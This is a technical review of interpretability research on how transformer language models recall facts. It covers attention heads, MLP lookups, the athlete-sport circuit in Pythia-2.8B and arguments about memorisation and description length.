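| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Every ablation made the answers worse, which supports the claim that the mechanisms work together. But the contribution of each of the four mechanisms varies greatly between kinds of fact, so they don't form a fixed procedure. Relation heads are crucial for countries but nearly dispensable for macronutrients. Subject heads matter little for sports, probably because mixed heads supply the information about the athlete.

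The dataset is small, with 106 handwritten prompts covering 10 relations. Chughtai and colleagues kept a prompt only if the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, though it usually came first. They also preferred relations with clear categories of answers, such as sports, countries and cities. Additivity should work best for these, because raising the scores of all sports rules out nearly everything else. For a company's chief executive, the model would have to raise the scores of most personal names, which narrows the choice much less.

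Most of the analysis concerns Pythia-2.8B. Chughtai and colleagues found the same three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B for the two relations they checked. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the relation heads depended more on the subject. One of them attended only to the words "plays the sport of", yet promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the name, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete. Information about the athlete had evidently reached those words before the head attended to them.

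The clearest test of whether contributions add up comes from newer models, though only for facts that depend on a year. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui let only the subject's tokens read the year, then only the last position, then both. They measured how far each condition raised the right answer's logit above that of an answer from another year. In three of the four models, the two separate gains summed to within 5% of the gain from both. In the fourth, a distilled DeepSeek model, the sum was 7% lower than the gain from both. The share supplied by the route through the subject again depended on the relation, ranging from 64% to 75% of the gain for political offices and from 20% to 46% for sports teams.

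The same experiments cast doubt on how common misfiring is. In every layer of all four models, changing the relation had a much larger effect than changing the year on which heads read from the subject. When Niwa and colleagues removed what the most relation-sensitive tenth of the heads read from the subject, the model's top answer changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for randomly chosen heads with similar contributions. So in these models the relation affects how heads read the subject, as Geva and colleagues proposed, even though the contributions of the two routes add together.

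### Passing the subject's name to the end

Chughtai and colleagues describe heads that carry attributes such as "Italy" to the last position. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Ang Lv and colleagues instead describe heads that carry the subject's name. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", combining 15 countries with 15 templates, and decoded the residual stream at the last position after each layer.

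The country's name became prominent at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two attention heads, one in each of these layers, had the largest positive effects on the answer. Both attended mainly to the country, and the more they attended to it, the more strongly they wrote its name at the last position. The MLP in layer 10 then shifted the prediction from the country to its capital.

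Lv and colleagues compare this to calling a function in a program, in which the heads pass "France" as the argument and the MLP layer applies "get the capital". The comparison comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They took the vector that an MLP layer in GPT-2 medium added when the model went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". They used it to replace the MLP outputs in the model's last six layers while the model continued the meaningless sequence "table mug free China table mug free". This made "Beijing" the top token. Across the world's capitals, the same vector raised the right city from about 10th place to 3rd on average, and to first place in 21% of cases. It had no real effect in about 37% of cases. The mechanism did not appear in relations where several subjects can share an answer.

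A vector taken from a prompt about Poland can't contain the fact that China's capital is Beijing. It seems to favour capitals in general, and the representation of China already in the residual stream has to determine which capital the model outputs. Lv and colleagues' result is similar. They approximated each MLP layer's output as a weighted combination of its inputs plus a constant vector. In layer 10, the part of this constant that affected the country and its capital pointed almost exactly from one to the other, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. For the MLP layer's whole output, the similarity was only 0.361. But they fitted one constant for all 15 countries, so it can't explain why the model chooses Paris for France and Rome for Italy.

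The function-call comparison therefore implies that the MLP layer holds more knowledge than these experiments show. Both results are also compatible with a sum in which the country's representation promotes things associated with the country and the MLP layer promotes capitals. The heads may also supply part of the answer. When Lv and colleagues applied the matrix of the layer 9 head to a country's bare token embedding, some of the correct capitals were among the top five tokens. This head, the most important one for passing on countries, therefore stores some capitals in its own weights. It was inactive on prompts about which company had developed a product, although the head in layer 10 was active on both tasks.

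The pattern was similar in two larger GPT-2 models and in Llama-2-7B, but not entirely in OPT-1.3B. On one prompt about England, an MLP layer in OPT shifted the prediction from "England" towards "not", as in "the capital of England is not", with a similarity of 0.778, compared with 0.1 for the shift towards "London". Lv and colleagues conclude that researchers have to examine such layers case by case.

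*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) gives better evidence that MLP layers at the last position use the subject. Yan and Jia asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor, and kept the cases where all three answers were correct. Attention mainly copied the subject's name to the last position, and MLP layers there raised all three answers. When Yan and Jia blocked the last position's attention to the subject, the MLP layers raised those answers less. In Pythia-2.8B, by contrast, the MLP layers' direct effect on the logits barely depended on the subject.

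### Where the lookup happens

If heads can pass on the subject's name, a model may not have to find the attribute at the subject's last token, where the three-step account places the lookup. It could instead map France to Paris inside a head's matrix, or in an MLP layer at the end of the prompt. The evidence that it does so is incomplete. Yan and Jia point out that it is difficult to tell whether a late MLP layer retrieves an answer from its own weights or amplifies one already in the residual stream. An attention head can copy a weak trace of "Paris" along with "France", and a later layer can then strengthen that trace.

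Tests at the subject's position do not settle the question either. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg froze the subject's vector at a given layer so that later layers could not change it. For most facts, the model still answered correctly when the freeze began in the early or middle layers, which they take to mean that the attribute was fully available by then. But the model could also answer "Paris" if the frozen vector only identified France and a later component at the last position supplied the capital.

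Under the additive view, a model can recall a fact through several of these routes at once, so finding another route does little to refute the view. It is more informative to measure how much each route contributes and whether it can produce the answer alone.

### Whether addition makes recall more compact

If several mechanisms together recall a single fact, its circuit has more components than if one mechanism recalled it alone. Among the ten heads that contributed most to the correct sport in Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues counted two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads. The MLP layers also contributed.

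A researcher can make the circuit look smaller by changing the measurement. If the score is the logit of "Italy" minus that of "Spain", any component that raises both by the same amount cancels out, which removes much of the relation's contribution. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the "Mary and John" task. Comparing the logits of "Mary" and "John" shows how the model selects one name over the other, but not why it predicts a name at all.

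Models reuse components across many facts. Relation heads and late MLP layers contribute for every subject, and a subject head that activates even when the prompt asks about a different relation can affect prompts with any relation. One relation head mattered for both sports and countries. But a shared head need not have a simple function. On 10,000 CounterFact prompts, the tokens that one of the subject heads for sport raised most included "tennis", "beer", "stock" and "gun".

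Chughtai and colleagues originally hoped to find a more efficient kind of sharing, in which different combinations of heads handle different kinds of facts. With enough combinations, a model could cover more kinds of facts than it has heads. This would require the relation to control which heads are active, and they saw too little of that control in Pythia-2.8B. Niwa and colleagues found relation-dependent heads in newer models, which makes this kind of sharing more plausible there.

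Addition shortens the description of how a model selects a fact. With 1,000 subjects and 50 relations, an additive model needs one update for each subject and one for each relation, or 1,050 updates, instead of a separate rule for each of up to 50,000 pairs. But addition doesn't shorten the description of the stored facts, because each subject's update has to contain all of that subject's attributes.

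Simple addition also fails when a subject has two attributes of the same kind. David Beckham is from England and played for a club in Spain. An update that favours everything about Beckham raises both countries, and so does an update that favours countries in general, so adding them does not distinguish "is from the country of" from "played for a club in the country of". The model can get both right only if the relation changes what its heads read from Beckham's name, which brings back some of the selective extraction in the three-step account.

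## The view that the lookup is distributed, from a study of 1,500 athletes

Both views so far mainly concern how a model reads attributes from an enriched name, and neither explains how the early layers enrich it. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to explain the enrichment neuron by neuron for one kind of fact, the sports that athletes play. They traced the lookup to five MLP layers of one model, but after six or seven person-months they still could not explain how the neurons in those layers carry it out. Their best guess is that the lookup is distributed over many neurons in several layers, with little further structure to find.

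### The task

The team used Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model they found that could do the task for a large number of athletes. Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". All the athletes played baseball, basketball or American football, so the golf example did not favour any of the three answers. Without an example, the model often predicted "his" or "her" as the next word.

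The team wanted to study superposition in a real language model instead of a toy one. People's names suited this purpose because different people's names share tokens, as in "Adam Smith", "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith". A model therefore usually cannot store facts about a person in the vector for a single token and has to combine the tokens first. The team expected combining them to involve heavy superposition.

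The researchers took several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept about 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this filter lets in some lucky guesses. A model that picked among three sports at random would be right about a third of the time, and those athletes would look like facts it had learned. Requiring a probability above 50% makes such cases rarer.

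### Reducing the circuit

The team simplified the model by working backwards from the end, checking at each step how many athletes it still classified correctly. They number layers from 0, so layer 2 is the third layer.

They first looked for the components that write the sport into the final prediction. For each head and MLP layer at the last position, they swapped in its output from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, but only along the direct path to the logits. Only a few components had any real effect. The six most important heads attended mainly to the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport was already available there. The most important was head 20 in layer 16, which is also among Chughtai and colleagues' subject heads. It carries the sport to the end of the prompt and also writes it back into the residual stream at the name, where the other five heads get much of their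 signal.

This allowed the team to replace everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear probe:

score(sport) = (x − x̄) W · u_sport

Here x is the residual stream at the last token of the name, x̄ is its average over the athletes, W is the fixed matrix of head 20, and u_sport is the unembedding column for "baseball", "basketball" or "football". The sport with the highest score is the answer. The probe consists of the model's own weights and was not trained, so it cannot overfit the way a trained classifier can. It classified 98% of the athletes correctly, compared with 100% for the full model, which the filter guarantees. Some of the errors probably come from long names that the model recognizes before the last token.

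The same probe was already right for about 90% of athletes by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. Some later MLP layers still contributed to what head 20 reads, and the team thinks these layers amplify the signal for a sport that earlier layers have already looked up.

The team then isolated the lookup with two changes. They removed all the text before the name, so that nothing in the input indicated that a sport was wanted, and they replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. Each change reduced accuracy only a little. Ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1 severely reduced accuracy, because those layers bring the parts of the name together. With both changes in place, only MLP layers act on the name after layer 1. The probe was right for 85% of athletes when the team stopped at layer 6, and for up to 94% when they included more layers. Layer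 6 is therefore a convenient place to stop, but the lookup continues past it. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with each added layer, with diminishing returns from about layer 5.

That left layers 0 and 1. In Pythia, the attention and MLP stages of a layer run in parallel, so the MLP in layer 0 sees only the embedding of the current token and works as a second embedding table. Removing the MLP in layer 1 cost about four percentage points. For names with exactly two tokens, the team could also fix the attention weights at their average values. The vector that enters layer 2 is then a simple sum:

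x = first(Michael) + last(Jordan) + b

Both "first" and "last" are tables with one vector per token, and b is a constant. The two tables let the model distinguish Duncan as a first name from Duncan as a surname. The sum passes through MLP layers 2 to 6, and the probe reads the result. This reduced model was right for 86% of the two-token athletes.

This circuit for many facts is compact when counted in layers. It consists of two attention layers, five of the model's 32 MLP layers and a probe made from one head. But its MLP layers contain about 50,000 neurons, more than 30 per athlete.

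### Whether the reduced circuit is enough

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested a version of this circuit more harshly. They left its connections alone and replaced the activations on every other connection with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Accuracy fell to 0%, below the 33% expected from random guessing. The circuit did much better when they used average activations instead.

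The results differ because average activations favour no particular sport, while activations from another athlete's prompt supply evidence for a wrong answer, which the circuit was too weak to outweigh. Miller and colleagues add that this does not refute the original study, whose aim was to find where recall happens, not to list every component involved. According to *Sports players official*, a documentation page for their software, the exact set of connections in the circuit is somewhat ambiguous. Their version included the MLP layers up to layer 15 and all six heads.

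So MLP layers 2 to 6 compute enough to identify the sport of most athletes, but the rest of the model also carries information about the sport. The smallest circuit that can answer "basketball" against opposing evidence would need more components than the reduced model has.

### Why the lookup has to be nonlinear

The reduced model starts from a sum of two name vectors. If the lookup were a linear function f of that sum, it would have to satisfy

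f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add up the same four name vectors. A basketball score of 1 for each player and 0 for each recombined name would make the left side 2 and the right side 0. Ameisen and colleagues' constraint on single neurons comes from the same identity, and here it applies to the lookup as a whole.

A linear readout of the name can still do better than chance, because some name tokens are correlated with a particular sport. Google DeepMind's team trained a linear probe on the summed name vectors, and it was right for about 50% of athletes it had not seen, compared with 33% for guessing. The MLP layers have to supply the remaining accuracy by responding to combinations of name tokens.

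### Two hypotheses about the neurons

A single neuron can recognize a combination by computing a logical AND. Let is_Michael be 1 when the first name is Michael and is_Jordan be 1 when the surname is Jordan, and let g return zero for any input that is not positive. Then g(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

The team's first hypothesis, single-step detokenization, was that many neurons perform the lookup in parallel. Each would read the name tokens directly and write out everything the model has learned about the person. One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so each neuron would fire for many athletes and each athlete would activate many neurons. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would compute (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan). It would also fire for Tim Jordan, and it would write some of Duncan's attributes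 when the name was Michael Jordan. These errors would do little harm if every neuron covered a different group of athletes, because the neurons that fire for Michael Jordan would all add his attributes, while the other athletes' attributes would vary from neuron to neuron and mostly cancel out.

Their second hypothesis, hash and lookup, has two stages. In computing, a hash function scrambles its input so that similar inputs give unrelated outputs. The earliest MLP layers would do this to names, giving Michael Jordan a vector nearly perpendicular to those of Michael Smith and everyone else. Later layers would look up the scrambled vectors. Once the vectors are nearly perpendicular, one neuron can recognize all baseball players without also responding to recombined names, if its input weights are the sum of the players' vectors. All the knowledge would be in the second stage, since even an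 untrained MLP layer should be reasonably good at scrambling.

The team stated both hypotheses in a strong form so that experiments could refute them, but did not expect either to be exactly true of a trained language model.

### Testing single-step detokenization

If every relevant neuron directly reads the name and writes the answer, the five MLP layers should not depend on one another's output. To test this, the team replaced what each layer passes to each later MLP layer with its average, while leaving its route to the attention heads intact. Performance fell significantly, especially when they cut the connections from layer 2. The damage was clearer in the model's loss than in its accuracy, as expected when many components each add a little to the same answer.

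This rules out only the simplest version of the hypothesis. Layer 2 might do something uninformative, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might have adapted to the doubled version. Cutting the connection would then hurt performance even though layer 2 looked up nothing.

A second test concerned different facts about one person. If a neuron detects "Michael Jordan" and writes out everything about him, it should matter for all those facts. The team found nine that the model could complete:

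- his sport, basketball
- his college's state, North Carolina
- the year of his NBA draft, 1984
- his team, the Chicago Bulls
- the team he owned, the Charlotte Hornets
- his film, *Space Jam*
- his league, the NBA
- the year he played at the Olympics, 1992
- his shirt number, 23

The team set each neuron in layers 2 to 6, one at a time, to its average over all the athletes, and measured the change in the log probability of each answer. For each pair of facts, they calculated the correlation between the effects across neurons. The correlations were very low, even between pairs as closely related as Jordan's sport and his league. The only moderate correlation was between the two years, 1984 and 1992, and the team had not predicted it and could not fully explain it.

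The result is hard to reconcile with neurons that each write all of a person's attributes, but neurons could still each write a few of them. The test also covers only one athlete, who is unusually famous, and it ablates one neuron at a time, so it would miss groups of neurons that compensate for one another.

The third test measured where the AND takes place. For any neuron, the team defined the nonlinear excess as

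E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(other first name, other surname)

where E is the average activation over names of that kind. The table works this out for three idealized neurons, with Keith and Smith standing in for all other names.

| Name | Neuron that adds its inputs | AND neuron | OR neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Keith Jordan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
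| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keith Smith | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonlinear excess | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The team combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames to get roughly 10,000 names to average over. They calculated each neuron's excess before and after the nonlinear function g. If the excess is already there before g, an earlier neuron must have computed the AND, and this one is passing it on. If it appears only after g, the neuron computed the AND itself. They weighted the increase across g by each neuron's direct effect on the sport through head 20, added up the results and compared the total with the whole nonlinear effect on the probe.

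Under single-step detokenization, the two should be about equal, but the median ratio was 23%. For a typical athlete, then, most of the nonlinear signal that reaches the probe depends on steps in earlier MLP layers. Nanda and colleagues regard this as strong evidence against the hypothesis, though they warn against relying too heavily on such a complicated measure, which required many subjective choices about which neurons to include and how to treat negative values. In their experience, the result held when they changed those choices, and no variant brought the ratio close to 100%.

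The three tests have different weaknesses, but all indicate that the lookup takes more than one step and that different facts about Jordan depend on largely different neurons.

### Testing hash and lookup

The team trained a linear probe on the residual stream after each layer, using 80% of the names, and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this with ten random splits because the dataset was small. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly across the layers, so even the earliest of the five layers add some information about the sport. If the early layers only scrambled the name, they would add no such information, and the probe should do no better on their output than on the raw name, then improve sharply where the lookup begins. Accuracy did jump noticeably between layers 4 and 5, which suggests that layer 5 does more of the lookup than the layers before it.

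Pure scrambling should also treat all names alike, whether or not they belong to anyone the model has learned about. The team tested this by pairing the athletes' first names and surnames in every combination. The MLP layers produced larger outputs for the real athletes' names than for the other combinations. This difference was already present in layer 1, which contributes little to looking up the sport. That layer seems to help later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, and so whether there is a sport to extract.

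The hypothesis did better on the prediction that early layers break up the linear structure of names. The team took an MLP layer's outputs for two athletes, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and found their midpoint. They did the same for the recombined names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, and measured the distance between the two midpoints. For a linear layer, the identity above makes this distance zero. They then divided the measured distance by the distance they got when they replaced the recombined names with two arbitrary unknown names. A ratio of 1 means that the midpoint for the recombined names is no closer to the athletes' midpoint than the midpoint for the arbitrary names is.

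Most layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7, with layer 2 slightly lower. The residual stream's score rose more slowly, from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. Any nonlinear layer will break linear structure to some extent, so the team also shuffled the weights within the layers and repeated the measurement. The shuffled layers scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training has evidently made these layers better at separating names that share a token.

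The early layers separated unknown names about as well as known ones, which fits the idea of a general scrambling step. This does not show that scrambling is their main function, and the probe results show that it is not their only one. The team settled on a weaker version in which early layers mostly scramble names but also add some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. They found this version useful but extremely hard to refute, because almost any network that gradually gets better at identifying a sport would fit it.

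### The baseball neuron

Neuron 6045 in layer 5 stood out from the rest for responding more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Its AUC is 0.893, meaning that a randomly chosen baseball player produces a higher activation than a randomly chosen other athlete 89.3% of the time.

The neuron also affects the model's answer. Its output passes through head 20 in layer 16, where it raises the logit of "baseball" and lowers that of "football". When the team set the neuron to its average value, the full model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. When they set it to zero, the loss rose to 0.559 and the probability fell to about 57%.

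The neuron seems to do some of the recognition itself, because when the team removed the directions that already indicate baseball from its input, the AUC only fell to 83%. It may also amplify a baseball signal from earlier layers, since its input and output weights point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.456, as they would in an amplifier.

The researchers hoped to show that the neuron recognizes players individually. They removed from each athlete's vector everything that could be built from the other athletes' vectors, and the neuron still picked out baseball players with an AUC of about 60%, where chance is 50%. They later realized that this proves little, because if every baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus random noise, the other players' noisy vectors don't capture that direction perfectly, and a trace of it survives the removal.

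This neuron is the closest thing in the study to a compact lookup, one component with a describable function that is used for hundreds of facts. But the model usually still gets baseball players right without it, so other neurons must hold much of the same information. The neuron responds to baseball and sometimes cricket in news articles, and on Wikipedia it also fires on "External" in "External links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". The team found no set of similar neurons that would account for the rest of the lookup.

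### Multi-token embeddings

The study does describe the output of the lookup well. Nanda and colleagues call it a multi-token embedding. The early layers in effect extend the model's embedding table from single tokens to known names that span several. "Michael Jordan" gets a single vector, and later heads can read attributes from it along particular directions, one of which represents "plays basketball". The early layers also have to identify which tokens make up the name, since Michael Jordan is two tokens but Queen Elizabeth II is three.

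This view agrees with Geva and colleagues' account of subject enrichment. When two people share a name, Nanda and colleagues guess that the model may either ignore the less famous one or retrieve a mixture that later layers sort out from the context.

Anthropic's interpretability team found similar stages in an 18-layer model, in preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates* (2024). Information about basketball was present at "Jordan" by layer 9, and many heads in later layers could read it. Those heads also worked for baseball and tennis, so extraction was less concentrated in one head than the Pythia probe might suggest.

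Anthropic's researchers also replaced the surnames of a handful of athletes with "Smith". The model's answer changed for some athletes, as it should if the model relies on the full name, but stayed the same for others. The researchers suspect that "Serena" is enough to suggest tennis, whereas "Michael" and "Babe" do not point to one sport. The model may therefore not need to combine tokens to recall facts about people with distinctive names, and even within a single relation some athletes are easier to look up than others.

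If early layers mostly assemble names and look them up, they should depend mainly on nearby text. Google DeepMind's team tested this on ordinary text from the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. They recorded the residual stream at a token twice, once with the full context and once with only the last few tokens. They then subtracted the average vector from each recording and measured the cosine similarity between the two. The similarity was high in early layers and declined gradually until about layer 10.

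Early layers take in the neighbouring tokens. When the team kept only the current token, the early vectors were much less similar, even after layer 0, so the current token's dominance alone does not explain their similarity.

Early layers specialize in local text only to a degree, and they also take in some distant text. Even after layer 0, similarities were often below 0.95, and a similarity of 0.9 leaves about 19% of the vector's squared length unexplained. The exceptions to local processing were mainly punctuation marks and common words such as "and" or "of". These need little assembly, so the model can use them for longer-range processing immediately. The specialization is much stronger for word fragments inside names, where the lookup matters most.

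### One relation and three answers

The athlete task was deliberately narrow. It covers one relation with three possible answers, in a model that is small by current standards, and the neuron-level work covers only two-token names. Nanda and colleagues chose facts that they did not expect to involve meaningful intermediate steps. They expect other simple facts about named things to work similarly, but not necessarily questions that require several steps or draw on richer structure, such as a hierarchy of categories. For example, a model might derive a country's continent from other facts it has stored about the country, whereas an athlete's sport does not follow from their name.

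The team also had limited data, with only about 1,500 facts to explain about 50,000 neurons that serve many other purposes. They estimate that Pythia-2.8B has learned more than 50,000 facts, of which the athletes' sports are a small, convenient sample. A neuron that looks meaningless across three sports might have a clear function across all the facts it serves. Conversely, the baseball neuron's function looks clearer among athletes than it does on Wikipedia.

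The evidence against particular mechanisms is therefore stronger than the evidence that no mechanism exists. The team tested two hypotheses based largely on Nanda's intuitions, and they acknowledge that there are many alternatives. In a later review of the project, Nanda described its results as fairly negative but still counted its circuit analysis among the most trustworthy work on factual recall. In the original series, the team recommends treating the early layers as a black box, partly because both hypotheses failed and partly because of a more general argument that memorized facts leave little structure to find.

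## The argument that a memorised table has no shorter description

Nanda and colleagues failed to explain the athlete lookup. In the fourth post of the series, Google DeepMind's team argues that this was to be expected, because if a network can only memorize its facts, its intermediate steps have no meaning that a person could discover. Nanda and colleagues may instead have failed because they tested the wrong hypotheses.

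### From memorization to meaningless steps

A task is pure memorization when the answers for some examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. The argument also depends on the distinction between microfeatures, which apply to one example or a few closely related ones (such as "is Michael Jordan"), and macrofeatures, which apply to many (such as "first name is George"). A macrofeature can support a general rule if it is relevant to the answer, but being called George has little to do with which sport someone plays.

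With these terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. In pure memorization, no general rule leads from known examples to new ones.
2. The inputs therefore have no relevant macrofeatures, since a relevant macrofeature would supply such a rule.
3. The network does not need irrelevant macrofeatures to find the answer, so the intermediate states of its lookup are only weighted mixtures of microfeatures.
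4. A circuit diagram needs intermediate steps that mean something. No such diagram exists for the lookup, unless writing out the whole table counts as one.

Imagine a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete. An exact description of it is

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + ...

which is just a table of the neuron's outputs. A layer adds up many such tables, and so does the whole network. Training has to find tables whose sum puts the right sport ahead for every athlete.

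Any network with a finite list of inputs can also be described by a table, including one that recognizes handwritten digits. But if a neuron in an image network has high values for exactly the images with a vertical edge on the left, "detects a vertical edge on the left" describes it much better than the table does. Google DeepMind's team claims that neurons in a network trained on pure memorization have no description better than the table.

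### Counting the bits

The table itself has a minimum length. If each of n names has one of k sports, assigned at random, there are kⁿ possible tables. A description that can pick out any one of them needs

log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k bits

Recording which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes 1,500 × 1.585, or about 2,377 bits. Some tables have shorter descriptions, such as "everyone plays baseball", but there are too few short descriptions to cover many tables. Fewer than one table in 20 million can be shortened by 25 bits or more. Unequal base rates reduce the average description length slightly, to about 2,230 bits if half the athletes played baseball, 30% basketball and 20% football.

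This count covers only the sports and takes the names as given. Recording which names belong to athletes would take many more bits. *Modern Minimal Perfect Hashing*, a survey by Lehmann, Mueller and colleagues (2025), states that storing a set of n names out of u possible ones takes at least about log₂(2.718 u/n) bits per name. With a million possible combinations of first name and surname, this is about 16,200 bits for 1,500 athletes. A network does not need to store this information if it is allowed to return some sport for every name, including names that belong to nobody.

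Nanda and colleagues make the same point in terms of minimum description length, the length of the shortest complete description of something. A giant lookup table has a high minimum description length, so they expect it to take many parameters to implement. This length grows in proportion to the number of facts, so no fixed set of rules can describe the whole table as more facts are added.

For the athletes alone, though, the bound is only about 300 bytes, and the table would fit on a single page. The five MLP layers that perform the lookup contain more than 250 million weights, which also serve many other purposes. The length of the table therefore can't explain why the neurons were so hard to understand. The bound applies only to the table's contents, so the scheme that stores them could have a shorter description.

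### Facts that follow rules of thumb

The first premise is true by definition for pure memorization, but many real facts are at least partly predictable. Google DeepMind's team calls these cases memorization with rules of thumb. For example, adding "s" usually forms an English plural, but a speaker has to memorize exceptions such as "children". A network that learns plurals can have a meaningful intermediate state for the rule, even if its handling of the exceptions remains opaque.

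Correlated attributes also shorten the table. If two yes-or-no attributes agree for 95% of people, storing both takes about 1.29 bits per person instead of 2. An athlete's league usually determines the sport, so a model that has stored the league could store the sport in almost no extra bits. Pythia-2.8B may not do this, since largely different neurons mattered for Michael Jordan's sport and his league.

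Recalling the athletes' sports is close to pure memorization. The linear probe on the name tokens was right about half the time for unseen athletes. If its errors are split evenly between the two wrong sports, the remaining uncertainty is 1.5 bits per athlete instead of 1.585. That saves about 130 of the 2,377 bits, before counting the description of the rule itself. A better rule might use the cultural origin of a name, but the team doubts that such patterns could come near the model's accuracy.

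Other datasets contain many more facts that are predictable. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which are the basis of much of the evidence for the three-step procedure. They judged that 510 of the answers probably rested on heuristics, such as a person's name suggesting a nationality or the subject sharing words with the answer. Another test, based on how often people view the subjects' Wikipedia pages, flagged 365 facts as probably too obscure for the model to have memorized. The two groups may overlap.

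Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, heuristics and guesswork. The heuristics prompts used invented people, about whom the model could not have memorized anything. For exact recall, causal tracing showed the familiar large role for middle MLP layers, but for heuristics and guesses, late MLP layers at the last position were critical. An average over ordinary factual prompts can therefore combine memorized facts with answers that follow a general rule, and the argument about memorization does not apply to those answers.

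### Whether the intermediate states must be meaningless

The third premise does not follow automatically even when a task has no general rule, because a network may represent a macrofeature it does not need. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained image networks on randomly assigned labels, which the networks could only memorize. The networks' weights still came to align with the main directions of variation in the images. These networks also learned a later task faster than networks that started from scratch, so they had evidently picked up general structure in their inputs.

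Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) challenge the argument more directly in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained transformers and other models to memorize which nodes are neighbours in a graph, where many separate paths lead out from one central node. No link can be inferred from the others, so the models have to memorize each one. A plain lookup would give each node an arbitrary vector and store the links in a weight matrix.

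The models gave similar vectors to nodes on the same path, even to the first and last nodes, which never appeared together in training. The vectors therefore represented which path a node was on, a property that many nodes share and that no single training example contains. Nothing obvious forced the models to organize the vectors this way. In small versions of the task, the same architectures could memorize the links even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the node vectors, and wide models learned a plain lookup within two training steps but took about 100 to learn the organized vectors.

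The bit-count argument still applies to the organized vectors. For graphs like this one, Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that a plain lookup takes at most twice as many bits as the vectors do. But the vectors do show that a memorizing network can have meaningful intermediate states. This result may matter little for athletes, because one athlete's sport is not linked to another's, and a plain lookup seems enough to explain how models handle unconnected facts. It is more relevant to facts that form chains, such as which countries border one another.

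The athlete model also has some meaningful intermediate states. "Plays basketball" applies to many athletes and is relevant to their sport, but Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind exclude it because it is available only after the lookup. However, the lookup happens gradually, and they accept that intermediate layers can contain a noisy version of the answer, as with the baseball neuron. Such states can show how close the model is to an answer, but they show little about how the model reached that point.

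A mixture of microfeatures can also be easy to interpret. If a model used one neuron per athlete, each neuron would have a clear meaning, and the diagram would be long but readable. That would be wasteful, though, and Nanda and colleagues argue that training does not strongly favour a readable arrangement over the many unreadable ones that work equally well.

### Long contents and a short procedure

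Like the phone book, a hash table, which is a standard way to store data, has long contents and a short lookup procedure. A program scrambles the name into a cell number, goes to that cell and reads the value. The cell numbers have no meaning, but a programmer can fully understand how the table works.

More economical schemes exist for what computer scientists call the retrieval problem. The task is to return the right value for every name in a set, while any answer will do for other names. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh (2008), in *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*, gave solutions that use little more space than the values themselves and described the procedures for reading them as "extremely simple". In a common version, three hash functions h₁, h₂ and h₃ assign each name x three cells of an array w. The builder fills the array so that, for every stored name,

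w[h₁(x)] + w[h₂(x)] + w[h₃(x)] = f(x)

where f(x) is the value to return. Walzer (2023), in *What if we tried Less Power?*, works through a small example that stores whether four names are male (0) or female (1) in an array of seven cells. Addition here means XOR, which gives 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even.

| Name | Cells read | Their contents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
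| John | 1, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Mary | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Paul | 1, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Lisa | 4, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

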